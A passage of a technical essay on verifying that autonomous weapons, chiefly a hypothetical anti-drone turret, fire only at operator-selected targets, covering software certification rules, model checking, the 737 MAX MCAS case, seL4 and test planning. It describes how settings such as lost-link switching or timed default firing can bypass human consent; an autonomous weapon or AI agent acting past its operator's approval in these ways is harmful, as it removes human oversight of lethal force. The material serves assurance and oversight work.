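- *Deactivated code* is code that the designers included on purpose but that does not run in some or all configurations. (*Dead code*, by contrast, is left over by mistake, and developers should remove it.)
- *Option-selectable software* has functions that someone can turn on or off through a software option. The maker must provide a means of preventing anyone from inadvertently selecting a combination that the authorities have not approved.
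- *User-modifiable software* is software that the airline may change without a new review. The maker must show that such changes cannot affect the protected part of the program.
- *Parameter data* is a separate file of values that changes how the program behaves without changing the program itself.

The evidence required for deactivated code depends on whether the code ever runs in service. If it runs in no approved configuration, the maker must show by analysis and testing that nothing can start it accidentally. If it runs in some configurations, the maker must also set up those configurations and test the code in them. Either way, the maker must still develop the code properly.

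The turret's automatic mode could fall into either category. If the maker sells the mode to nobody and has left it in the program for a future product, what matters is whether anything can start it. The maker may need a mathematical proof to show convincingly that nothing can. If the maker sells a licence key that unlocks the mode, the mode is meant to run in the unlocked configuration, and the maker has to test it in that configuration. A buyer without the key would then own a turret whose automatic mode was fully tested but not enabled.

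If the crew can select automatic mode from the console, its code is active, not deactivated. A switch that pilots use in flight, such as an autopilot selector, is likewise an ordinary input to the program, and the code for every position is active. The turret's maker would have to verify automatic mode as thoroughly as the other modes, even if the crew's orders forbade its use.

Mission files and lost-link settings are closest to parameter data. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a paper from a user group of the two organisations that publish DO-178C, gives examples of files that switch functions on or off. When the file is complete before the authorities certify the product, any later change requires analysis of its effects, renewed verification and recertification. In other cases, the factory or even the airline fills in the values after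 certification.

One of the forum's examples is an engine controller whose pressure sensor needs its own calibration file. There could be hundreds or thousands of these files, too many to check in advance, so the maker uses one or more sample files to verify the program against the permitted structure and range of values. The factory later checks each real file as part of its unit's acceptance test. A weapon's maker could take the same approach to settings with too many combinations to test, like the turret's time limit in whole seconds.

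However, checking that values are in range is not enough, since the forum warns that wrong data within the valid range can still affect safety. For example, "After eight seconds, fire" is a valid value for the turret's time limit, but it contradicts the declaration when the turret is in "approve each target" mode.

One aircraft maker in the forum's examples checks for incompatible combinations of values as well as for values out of range. For the turret, three rules would be enough:

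1. Reject supervised and automatic mode.
2. Reject switching to automatic when the link fails.
3. Reject firing after a period of silence if the mode is "approve each target".

The first rule excludes 144 configurations, the second another 48, and the third another 16. Together they exclude all 208 that conflict with the declaration and keep the 80 that fit it. This serves the customer better than deleting every troublesome option, which would leave only 64. But the rules work only if every change to the settings must go through the program that enforces the rules.

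The forum's *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022) explains the two DO-178C objectives specific to parameter files. The first is that the file is correct and complete, meaning that it contains every element the requirements define and nothing else, and that each value is right and consistent with the others. The second is that verification has covered every element of the file. Only the first applies at Level D, the second-lowest level.

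These objectives concern the values in a particular file, so a file with "switch to automatic" needs its own verification even if a file with "hold fire" has been shown to be correct. Verifying each file separately is practical when technicians load it in a hangar and record the result, but a crew that changes its turret's settings under attack has no time to do so.

None of the turret's autonomy settings could qualify as user-modifiable software, the most permissive category. The forum accepts this classification for a data file only if changes to the file have no adverse effect on safety, operational capabilities, crew workload, the protected software or the mechanism that protects it.

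Other industries have reached similar conclusions. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes guidance on systems whose behaviour depends on data, with more work expected when the data can change the system more freely. Europe's railway software standard, EN 50716, sets out a separate process for preparing, verifying and testing the data that adapts a general signalling program to one station. Both standards treat changing the data as engineering work that is recorded. A weapon's mode switch has no such process unless its designers or owners add one.

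### Testing after a change

Section 3 of the directive's January 2023 text sets the rules for changes to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however they were procured. After initial operational testing, any further change must undergo enough verification and testing to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use simulation and other automated tools where feasible.

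The Department of Defense requires a search for new operating states, but lets the Pentagon's operational test office decide on any extra tests that follow. Even a change to the state transition matrix only "may require" retesting of the whole system, so the matrix could change without such a test.

There is good reason to treat changed transitions more seriously than new states. Suppose testers have examined the turret thoroughly in "approve each target" mode and in automatic mode, and an update then lets it switch from the first to the second when the link fails. The turret can now start firing on its own while the operator believes it is waiting for approval. Testing each mode separately would not reveal this, because both modes would still pass their old tests.

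Whether the matrix records such a change depends on how the engineers drew it. A matrix drawn for the current configuration gains a transition when the lost-link setting changes from "hold fire" to "switch to automatic". A matrix drawn for everything the program can do already includes that transition, so it stays the same. This broader matrix is better evidence of what the weapon can do, but it is worse at triggering a retest. A matrix that lists every possible transition along with the settings that allow it would give an inspector both benefits.

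The rules may also have to cope with very frequent changes. The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms. This is sensible because engineers may need to correct dangerous behaviour quickly, but each correction can make earlier test results out of date. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, point out that traditional testing gives only a snapshot of a system with no stable end state. They wrote mainly about systems that learn, but an ordinary program updated every month presents much the same difficulty.

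### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation's rules did not prevent a well-known failure of this kind. The 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so the program would also work at low speed.

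The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the version of the safety analysis Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still listed the old limit of 0.6 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the new limit but key certification engineers did not.

Boeing did assess the larger movement. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board in 2019, the company rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, even at the new limit, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. But its simulator tests did not reproduce a false sensor reading together with all the alarms it would set off. MCAS could also move the tail by more than 2.5 degrees in total, because it could activate again seconds after the pilots had countered it. In October 2018 and March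 2019, on each of two airliners, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both airliners crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The MCAS limit was a design value that Boeing changed before certification and airlines could not adjust. The case is therefore closest to a maker's update to the turret, and a setting that the crew can change would be even harder to keep consistent with its safety analysis. The MCAS case also shows why a hazard analysis should list its assumptions about people. If the turret's analysis relies on the operator to reject bad targets, changing the time limit to "after eight seconds, fire" removes the safeguard that the rating depends on, even though it alters only one value.

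### Assuring the highest level anyone can load

Assuring every weapon at the highest level of autonomy its settings allow would avoid many of these problems. The turret would then need the evidence for automatic mode even if its owner never intended to use it. Declaring a lower level would not reduce the evidence required, and a crew that changed the settings in a hurry would still be using a mode the engineers had analysed. MIL-STD-882E leans towards this rule, since it calls for assessing each hazard "across all system modes". Its software tables do not specify which control category to use when a function's category depends on a setting, but it would be odd to assess the hazard in every mode and then base the category on the least autonomous one.

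The objection to testing at the highest loadable level is that it wastes effort on modes nobody will use. Live tests are expensive, and an army learns little about a turret it operates with approvals by testing its automatic mode. The rule could also backfire, because an army that had paid to prove its automatic mode would find it easier to start using it. And "highest loadable level" has no limit if it includes programs the maker has not written yet.

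The last point can be answered easily by applying the rule to the installed software and to every setting that someone can change without installing a new program. The objection about cost is stronger for testing than for code analysis. Engineers analyse code once for each software build, so the turret needs two analyses however many settings it has. The amount of testing grows with the number of configurations. If each one needed 50 test engagements, testing all 288 would take 14,400, while testing the 80 that fit the declaration would take 4,000.

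It therefore makes sense to split the rule. The code that controls firing, approval and changes of mode should get the analysis for the highest loadable level, because a fault there could make the declaration false in any configuration. Tests of how well the turret performs in automatic mode, such as how often it mistakes a bird for a drone, can wait until someone wants to use that mode, provided the maker locks it and shows that the lock works. Without that evidence, the turret should get the full tests, because a crew could end up using automatic mode.

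A maker that considers even this too expensive can remove the automatic mode from the product. That may be a real loss to a customer who wants the mode in reserve for a mass attack, but such a customer intends to use it and so can't reasonably object to testing it.

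## Proving what the software can do under every setting

An inspector analyses the turret's firing code to find out whether any sequence of events can make the gun fire at a target no operator selected. If the inspector has the source code, they can begin by reading it.

### Reading the code

The inspector finds every instruction that can send the fire command and traces the code that leads to each one backwards, producing a graph whose points are steps in the program and whose arrows show which step can follow which. To test whether the software must pass the consent check before it can fire, the inspector deletes the check from the graph. If a route still runs from start-up to the fire command, the software may be able to fire without consent by following that route. Software tools can build the graph and do most of the searching for routes.

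For the turret, the search would find routes through supervised mode, automatic mode and the lost-link switch to automatic. It might also find routes missing from the manual, such as one through a maintenance routine that test-fires the gun.

A route that passes through the consent check can still be unsafe. The check might accept an approval the operator gave for an earlier target, or treat eight seconds of silence as approval. A bug elsewhere in the program could overwrite the memory that holds the approval. The graph is good at revealing that a check is missing, but it is poor at revealing faults like these.

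Researchers have used code inspection to score the autonomy of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for such agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: its possible actions, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can observe it. They relied mainly on particular settings in the code and didn't run the applications. Seven of the ten received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement.

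Three researchers scored every application. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement. It was only 0.30 for possible actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that do not appear in the framework's settings.

Much of this method would also work for an initial inspection of a weapon. It is cheap, requires no firing, and lets inspectors apply one list of settings to many products. Cihon and colleagues also found that most developers kept the framework's default settings for human oversight, so an inspector should record what a weapon does when its settings are left at their defaults.

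But a score based on individual settings could miss the turret's time limit. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", an agent asks for human input after every step, and the scoring table counts this as lower autonomy. Yet the agent may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply, much as the turret can fire after eight seconds in "approve each target" mode. An application can also contain one agent that consults the user and several others that never do. To detect such combinations, an inspector has to analyse how the settings work together.

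### Checking every reachable state

*Model checking* automates that analysis for one configuration. Engineers describe the software as a set of states and the transitions between them, and write the required property in a formal notation. A program then searches every reachable state for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the sequence of events that leads to the violation, called a *counterexample*.

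For the turret, the property is still that fire implies a prior operator selection that remains valid. A model checker needs this as a statement about the order of events:

**At all times, if the software permits fire at *x*, then an operator has selected *x* and nothing has ended that selection since.**

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, this is written G(*fire(x)* → (¬*end(x)* S *select(x)*)). G means "always", → "implies", ¬ "not" and S "since". The event *end(x)* is anything that makes a selection invalid, such as a cancellation or an expired time limit.

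People have to do this translation. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues observed that engineers could not yet feed written standards directly to checking tools, and that most standards said little about autonomy. Whoever defines *select(x)* for the turret decides whether silence counts as selection, so an inspector should read the definition before the result.

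The number of states can grow quickly. If the turret tracks 20 drones and each can be in any of five stages of engagement, there are 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) combinations. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes several ways to make checking them more manageable. A model checker can represent large sets of states as single formulas, merge states whose differences do not matter, or exploit symmetry. For example, if the turret's software treats all drones alike, it may be enough to prove the property for one arbitrary drone.

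Engineers can also use *theorem proving*, in which they write a logical argument that the property holds and a computer checks each step. It can cover systems with an unlimited number of states, but it has traditionally taken much more skilled work.

Either way, the result applies to the real weapon only if the model matches the program. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an assurance case built on model checking, with the main claim split into three: the formal property captures what people meant, the search found no violation, and a successful search justifies the conclusion. The model checker's output supports the second claim, while the other two rest on expert opinion.

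### Checking every configuration at once

Running the model checker on each of the turret's 288 configurations would be feasible, but doing the same for larger products is impractical. *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019) cites a project that tested all 26,256 variants of JHipster, a web-application generator with 48 optional features. Setting up the tests took eight person-months, and running them took 4,376 hours of computing.

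*Product-family analysis* avoids much of the repetition by checking all the variants together. It uses a *feature model*, which defines the allowed combinations of options, and a *featured transition system*, a single diagram of the whole family's behaviour with each transition labelled with the variants that can take it. Cordy and colleagues illustrate this with a vending machine that comes in 12 variants. Only the variants that sell tea can take the transition that serves it, and only those that charge for drinks can take the one that asks for payment.

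A reduced version of the turret shows how the analysis works. It keeps three of the turret's six settings, the mode, the lost-link behaviour and the time limit, which leaves 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. The turret starts in the *idle* state. The table omits steps that return it to *idle*, such as an operator's refusal.

| From | To | Event | Configurations that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Selected | Operator aims at a target | Manual (9) |
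| Idle | Asking | Software finds a target and requests approval | Approve each target (9) |
| Asking | Selected | Operator approves | Approve each target (9) |
| Asking | *Fires at unselected target* | Eight seconds pass | Approve each target, with "after eight seconds, fire" (3) |
| Idle | Self-directed | Software starts selecting targets | Supervised or automatic (18) |
| Idle | Self-directed | Link fails | "Switch to automatic" (12) |
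| Selected | Fires at selected target | Gun fires | All (36) |
| Self-directed | *Fires at unselected target* | Gun fires | All (36) |

The search begins in the idle state with all 36 configurations and records which ones can reach each state. Suppose it first follows the route through supervised and automatic modes. It finds that 18 configurations can reach the self-directed state and from there can fire at an unselected target. It then finds that a failed link leads to the self-directed state in 12 configurations. Six of these are already on record, so the search continues with only the other six. Three configurations allow the eight-second route, and two of them are new. Therefore, 26 of the 36 configurations violate the property.

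The output is an exact description of those 26, with a counterexample for each:

**the mode is supervised or automatic; or a failed link switches the turret to automatic; or the mode is "approve each target" and silence leads to fire.**

If the three dropped settings do not affect consent, restoring them multiplies the count by eight and gives 208, as before. The description also matches the three rules for rejecting a bad settings file. An engineer could work out those rules by hand, but the search derives them from the program's behaviour, so it can find a combination that nobody thought of.

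Suppose build 2 keeps an operator's approval valid for two seconds after a drone disappears from view, and sometimes gives that drone's track number to a different drone. If the model includes track numbers, the analysis of both builds would add "build 2 and approve each target" to the description. Then 56 of the 72 configurations would fail, instead of 52.

In the worst case, family analysis is slower than checking variants one by one. Cordy and colleagues give an upper bound on its running time proportional to the size of the diagram times 2²ᶠ, where *f* is the number of features, so each extra on-off feature multiplies the bound by four. In practice, family analysis can be faster because variants usually share most of their behaviour. *Long-Term Average Cost in Featured Transition Systems* (2016) cites experiments in which one family method ran 2 to 38 times faster than separate checks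 and another ran several orders of magnitude faster.

The basic method assumes that a configuration stays fixed during a run. If the analyst instead treats the turret's mode as part of the operating state, only nine configurations remain, and all of them fail.

Some families have no fixed size, such as the possible configurations of a command post that can control any number of turrets. Pettinau and Matheja (2026) describe an algorithm for infinite families generated by a set of construction rules in *CTL\* Model Checking on Infinite Families of Finite-State Labeled Transition Systems*. The algorithm can determine whether all, some or only finitely many members satisfy a property, though their experiments are at an early stage.

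A software update can invalidate part of the evidence for some configurations and leave the rest intact. Murphy and colleagues' method produces one assurance case for a product family and, after a change, identifies which parts may need revision for which products. They demonstrated it on a family of medical devices. For the turret, it could show that a change to the lost-link code affects the argument for one option but not the one for "hold fire".

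### Removing, disabling or forbidding a mode

To keep the turret out of automatic operation, a manufacturer or an army can delete the code, lock the setting or order the crew not to use it. These methods support very different proofs.

| Method | What a proof can establish | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the code from the build | The gun cannot fire at an unselected target under any remaining setting | The turret runs this build, and nobody replaces it |
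| Disable the mode by a setting | The gun cannot do so under the present settings, and nobody can change them without a key | Only trusted people have the key, they do not use it, and no fault alters the stored setting |
| Forbid the mode by procedure | The gun cannot do so while the crew obeys the order | The crew obeys |

Removal gives the strongest result, but the maker has to remove transitions as well as menu options. Deleting supervised and automatic modes from the reduced turret's menu would leave 18 configurations. Eight of these would still violate the property, because a lost link can still start automatic operation and an expired time limit can still lead to firing. Deleting those two transitions as well makes the self-directed state unreachable, so the maker can also delete the code that only that state uses. Murphy and colleagues describe the same procedure for deriving one product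 from a family, which drops the elements that the product's configuration excludes and then whatever has become unreachable. Eight configurations of the turret would remain, all of which satisfy the property.

The tracking and firing code has to stay because "approve each target" mode needs it, so a programmer could fairly easily restore automatic operation in a later build. The proof covers only the build that engineers analysed, and someone still has to confirm that this build is the one installed.

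If a mode is disabled but still in the software, engineers also have to prove that the lock works. Their model should cover every way to change the setting, including the maintenance port, the mission file and the remote licence server. Even with a perfect proof, a single authorised message could still switch the turret to automatic operation. That may be acceptable to an army checking its own weapons, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust whoever can authorise the change.

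When only an order forbids automatic mode, a model checker will immediately find a counterexample in which the crew selects that mode and the gun fires. An analyst can then assume that nobody selects it and run the search again. The second search is still useful because it identifies orders that cannot work, such as a ban on automatic mode when a failed link can still start that mode.

### A helicopter that checks who is in command

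The best evidence that such methods work on real vehicles comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It was designed to protect against hackers, and its trials did not involve weapons. But one of the properties its engineers verified resembles a consent check.

The main aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Ground stations control it through a NATO protocol that gives each station a level of authority. One station might be allowed to point the camera, while another can change the route. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, modelled this protocol and used a model checker to verify that the helicopter does not act on messages from a station with too little authority, and that it grants authority only when its current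 state and the mission's permissions allow.

The software ran on two computers, one for flight control and one for communications and the camera. The team installed seL4 on the communications computer. seL4 is a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and controls which of them can exchange messages. Its developers had used theorem proving to show that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave as specified. They had also proved that, under a suitable access policy, no program can alter data the policy puts off limits.

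*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the trials. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the helicopter's original software and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere they chose. In February 2017, the rebuilt version flew a mission with a safety pilot aboard while under attack from its own camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft still flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls. Cofer and colleagues report that the hackers, who had the source code and design documents, found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts.

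Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding, which suggests that a weapons maker could learn the methods. The programme also applied seL4 to a ground robot and a heavy military truck, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, a research group that worked on seL4.

Most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness, and the flight-control computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The engineers relied on the communications computer to shield the flight-control computer from the outside world. They proved properties of seL4, of some connections between programs and of the design, but they did not combine these proofs into one theorem about the aircraft. The proof about authority also relied on assumptions about individual programs, which engineers had to support by other means, such as testing.

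Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. This assumption is sensible for keeping hackers out, but it limits what the proof can show about autonomy. A HACMS-style proof would still hold if a command program with valid credentials sent the turret all its approvals. To show that a person selected the target, the analysis has to extend to the console where the person presses the button.

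The trials do suggest a good design for the turret. Its maker could put the consent check in a separate small program, connect only that program to the trigger, and use a verified core such as seL4 to isolate it from all other software. Engineers would then have to prove only the core, the small program and its connections to the console and the trigger. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends code isolation, formal verification and assurance cases, so American test teams already have official encouragement to look for such designs. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warns that the approach is less useful when a property depends on many large programs, or when the connections between them change during operation.

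### Licensing one mode at a time

Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, considered how officials could use formal evidence to approve an autonomous system. They proposed something like a driving licence, which would permit particular missions in particular environments under a particular concept of operations. Applicants would support each claim about the system with a kind of assurance case, drawing on proofs, tests and development records.

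Tate and colleagues expected that a system with several modes, from remote control to full autonomy, would probably not be licensed for all of them at once. The turret might first get a licence for "approve each target" over one airbase, and later for supervised mode once the army had gained experience. An army following this plan would have a reason to keep unlicensed modes installed, so it would make sense for the first licence to require proof that nobody can enter those modes without a new decision by the licensing authority.

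Military safety boards already do something similar. The Institute for Defense Analyses described American weapon and software safety boards as essentially certifying bodies, but found their work poorly integrated with development and other testing. Poor integration matters for proof because a maker can isolate the consent check much more cheaply during design than after a board has asked for it.

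Tate and colleagues did not think proof alone was enough for a licence. They pointed out that engineers might prove that a robot's software correctly follows its route-planning method even though the method fails to find a safe route. The drone swarm's area-and-time rule has the same weakness, since software can follow it exactly and still attack tanks that nobody selected.

They also considered formal verification slow and often intractable, even for small autonomous systems. That judgment dates from 2016 and concerns whole systems, many of which would learn. The turret's authority logic is much easier to verify because it consists of a few states and explicit rules. They argued that a system that keeps learning in service needs continuous certification, since its behaviour may no longer match what the licensing authority approved.

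### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about software depends on how that software is translated and run. Engineers usually analyse source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. Compilers also rearrange and delete instructions to make programs faster, and in a badly written program they can delete a safety check. The seL4 developers addressed this by proving, for one family of processors, that the translated program keeps the meaning of the source code. A turret maker could do the same for its consent check, or use a compiler with its own proof of correctness.

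Hardware is harder to cover with a proof. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, acknowledged that the proofs represented the processor's memory-management unit and caches only abstractly and did not yet cover seL4's start-up. A proof for a weapon would also have to assume sound wiring, since a short circuit in the trigger could fire the gun without any command from the software. To complete a proof, engineers must at least write down such assumptions, which they can then test separately.

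Target recognition is a more serious limit. Many weapons recognise targets with a neural network, which learns from example images and has no explicit rules for an engineer to check. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that such "black box" components lead to unknown performance in situations testers have not tried.

Engineers can verify the authority logic without assuming that the network is right. In their model, they can let the network produce any output and prove that the gun still never fires at a track that no operator selected. This proof holds even if the network classifies every bird as a drone, and retraining the network does not invalidate it as long as the rest of the software stays the same.

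But the proof is about tracks, and the operator means to select an object. The network may label a friendly drone as hostile on the operator's screen, or the tracking software may attach an approval to the wrong drone. The proof would remain valid in either case. If such errors occurred in one of every 200 approved engagements, the gun would fire at about five drones the operator did not mean to select in every 1,000 engagements.

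Aviation research gives some idea of how such failures arise. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020) wrote a formal specification for how an unmanned helicopter should decide whether to land, and analysed it with a theorem prover. He separately studied flight tests of an existing autonomous landing system, which could complete the task under controlled conditions but not in situations its designers had not anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgment. His simulations also showed that as sensors degrade, they eventually give an aircraft too little information for sound decisions, however good its decision rules are.

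The gap between track and object matters least when an operator picks one drone in clear view and the turret fires a second later. It matters much more for the swarm, whose software must recognise the selected tanks 20 minutes after the operator last saw them. A proof can establish that the software applies its matching rule to every tank, but only trials can show how often the rule picks the right ones.

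## Testing a weapon against its declared level

Testing can refute the turret's declared level, because one shot at a target no human selected is enough. In a good test, testers therefore try hard to make the weapon violate its declared level. They can do this without the source code, which helps when the maker refuses to share it.

Most of these attempts need no ammunition. Testers can disconnect the gun and record the electrical signal the software sends to permit firing, so a mistaken "shot" does no harm and they can repeat a run within minutes. They should also film the drones and the console, because the turret's log may link an approval to the wrong drone.

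### Provoking an unapproved shot

The simplest test is to withhold approval. The testers set the turret to "approve each target", fly a drone towards the base and tell the operator not to touch the console. The gun should not fire, however close the drone comes. The testers have to wait until every time limit has expired, because the software may fire by default when a request goes unanswered. If the crew can set the limit to 60 seconds, a 30-second run is too short. The testers should also repeat the test with several drones at once, so that some requests expire while the operator is answering others.

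An explicit refusal needs its own test. In it, the operator refuses to approve firing on a drone, which then flies behind a building and reappears. The software may give the drone a new track number and request approval again, but the weapon must not fire without that approval.

The next test checks whether the weapon fires at targets that nobody selected. The operator approves one drone, and a second crosses its path just before the gun fires. If the software swaps the two tracks, the gun may shoot the wrong drone, and the error will be visible only on film.

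Testers also cut the data link at different moments: before the software sends an approval request, while the request is pending, after the operator has approved, and during the burst. They also test restoring the link, because an approval that the operator sent as the link failed may arrive half a minute late, when the gun is aimed at a different drone.

Testers can cut the communications link on a test stand by pulling out a cable, but aircraft in flight need a safer method. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes one used in a Pentagon research programme on drones that work as a team under jamming. When an aircraft came too close to a simulated jammer, a program on board intercepted incoming messages before they reached the autonomy software. To imitate the loss of satellite navigation, the testers fed the software an increasingly false position.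 In the next phase, they planned to add simulated targets to the aircraft's list of recognised objects and delete real ones from it.

Targets inserted at that point bypass the sensors and the recognition software, so testers can't use them to measure how well a weapon distinguishes a drone from a bird. They are ideal for testing a consent check, because testers can easily present hundreds of unselected targets and see whether the software permits fire at any of them.

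Testers can look for further cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a form of hazard analysis. It covers four ways a command can be unsafe: it is missing, it is given when it should not be, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or too briefly. An approval that stays in force after its target is gone is an example of the last. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense describes a team that applied this analysis to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may not have been safe.

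### Changing mode in mid-engagement

Handovers are a likely place for faults in the turret too. A crew can switch from any of its four modes to any of the other three. That makes 12 changes, counting each direction separately because the software has to discard different things each way.

| From | To | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Approve each target | The software asks before firing at any drone except the one the operator was aiming at |
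| Manual | Supervised | The console shows the new mode before the software selects its first target |
| Manual | Automatic | The console warns the crew that they are about to lose the stop control |
| Approve each target | Manual | Open requests lapse, so a late "yes" does not fire the gun |
| Approve each target | Supervised | Drones that the operator refused stay refused |
| Approve each target | Automatic | Only a deliberate command by the crew causes the change |
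| Supervised | Manual | The gun releases the target that the software chose |
| Supervised | Approve each target | The software asks for approval before firing again at its own target |
| Supervised | Automatic | A stop order sent just before the change still takes effect |
| Automatic | Manual | A burst already under way stops |
| Automatic | Approve each target | Targets waiting in the queue lose their permission |
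| Automatic | Supervised | The stop control works on the current engagement |

Six of these changes end in manual or "approve each target" mode, where the declaration should hold. If the gun then fires at a target the software chose earlier, the declaration is false. After the other six, the software may select its own targets, so tests of those changes mainly show whether the crew ordered the change and knew about it.

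Each change of setting needs several runs, because testers can switch while the software is tracking a drone or waiting for an answer, just before the turret fires, and during the burst. This gives up to 48 test items. Testers also need runs in which a failed link, rather than the crew, switches the turret to automatic.

### How many trials are enough

If no test produces a forbidden shot, the question becomes how rare such shots are. Count as a failure any shot that the current settings should have prevented. This definition also works for automatic mode, in which the gun could still fire outside its zone. If the weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a weapon with exactly that failure rate would pass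 at most 5 percent of the time:

**0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2**

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fires a forbidden shot in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements, testers need 2,995 trials without a failure, and the result covers only one configuration. Testing all 288 configurations would take 862,560 trials, or almost 12 years at 200 a day. Testing only the 80 that fit the declaration would still take 239,600. The standard is also modest, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten forbidden shots over 10,000 engagements.

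Testers could instead spread 2,995 trials at random over the 288 configurations, about ten for each. If no trial failed, the result would put an upper limit on the average failure rate, but a single configuration could still fail in 28 percent of its engagements while the average stayed below 1 in 1,000. This smaller test would almost certainly expose a configuration that always fails. If one configuration failed one time in ten and the others never did, the test would have about a 35 percent chance of missing it.

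The assumption that trials are independent is harder to satisfy than the required number of trials. Software usually does the same thing given the same inputs, so replaying one drone's flight 2,995 times is closer to one trial than to 2,995. Testers have to vary the weather, terrain, number of drones and timing of each event roughly as they vary in real use. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions.

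An enemy also chooses conditions deliberately. Scheidt and colleagues warn that adversaries are likely to study how a system behaves and design responses that statistical testing would not uncover. If the turret switches to automatic when its link fails, an enemy who learns this can jam the link on every attack. A failure rate measured in tests where the link failed only occasionally and by accident would then be far too low.

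### Covering combinations of settings

*Combinatorial testing* saves effort by assuming that most faults depend on only a few values. In its commonest form, *pairwise testing*, every pair of values from two different settings appears together in at least one test. The turret has 105 such pairs, and one test covers 15 of them. Its four modes and three lost-link options alone make 12 pairs, and no single test can include two of those, so at least 12 tests are necessary. They are also sufficient:

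| Test | Mode | Link lost | After eight seconds | Targets | Zone | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | Hold fire | No limit | Named models | Base | 1 |
| 2 | Manual | Finish, then hold | Drop target | Any small aircraft | Base | 2 |
| 3 | Manual | Go automatic | Fire | Named models | Wider | 2 |
| 4 | Approve | Hold fire | Drop target | Any small aircraft | Wider | 1 |
| 5 | Approve | Finish, then hold | Fire | Named models | Wider | 1 |
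| 6 | Approve | Go automatic | No limit | Any small aircraft | Base | 2 |
| 7 | Supervised | Hold fire | Fire | Named models | Base | 2 |
| 8 | Supervised | Finish, then hold | No limit | Named models | Wider | 1 |
| 9 | Supervised | Go automatic | Drop target | Any small aircraft | Base | 1 |
| 10 | Automatic | Hold fire | No limit | Any small aircraft | Wider | 2 |
| 11 | Automatic | Finish, then hold | Drop target | Named models | Base | 1 |
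| 12 | Automatic | Go automatic | Fire | Any small aircraft | Wider | 1 |

At 2,995 trials per row, the total falls from 862,560 trials to 35,940. Test 5 would expose the time limit after which the weapon fires, and test 6 would expose the switch to automatic. But only tests 1, 2 and 4 use configurations in which the declaration is supposed to be true. Testers who want to challenge the declaration should build a second set of tests from the 80 configurations of that kind.

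The 12 tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings have particular values. For example, the eight-second countdown might run on the console, which sends the gun a message to drop the target when time runs out. If the link fails during the countdown, that message never arrives. The turret, set to finish its current engagement, treats the waiting drone as current and fires at it. This fault occurs only with "approve each target", "finish, then hold" and "drop target" together, and none of the 12 tests combines them. Test 5 comes close, but there the gun fires after eight seconds anyway, which would hide the second cause of firing. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 36 tests.

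Only data on real faults can show how many values must combine to trigger one. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) brought together fault reports on several kinds of software. The table gives the cumulative percentage of faults that a given number of values was enough to trigger, counting inputs as well as settings.

| Number of values | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
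|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

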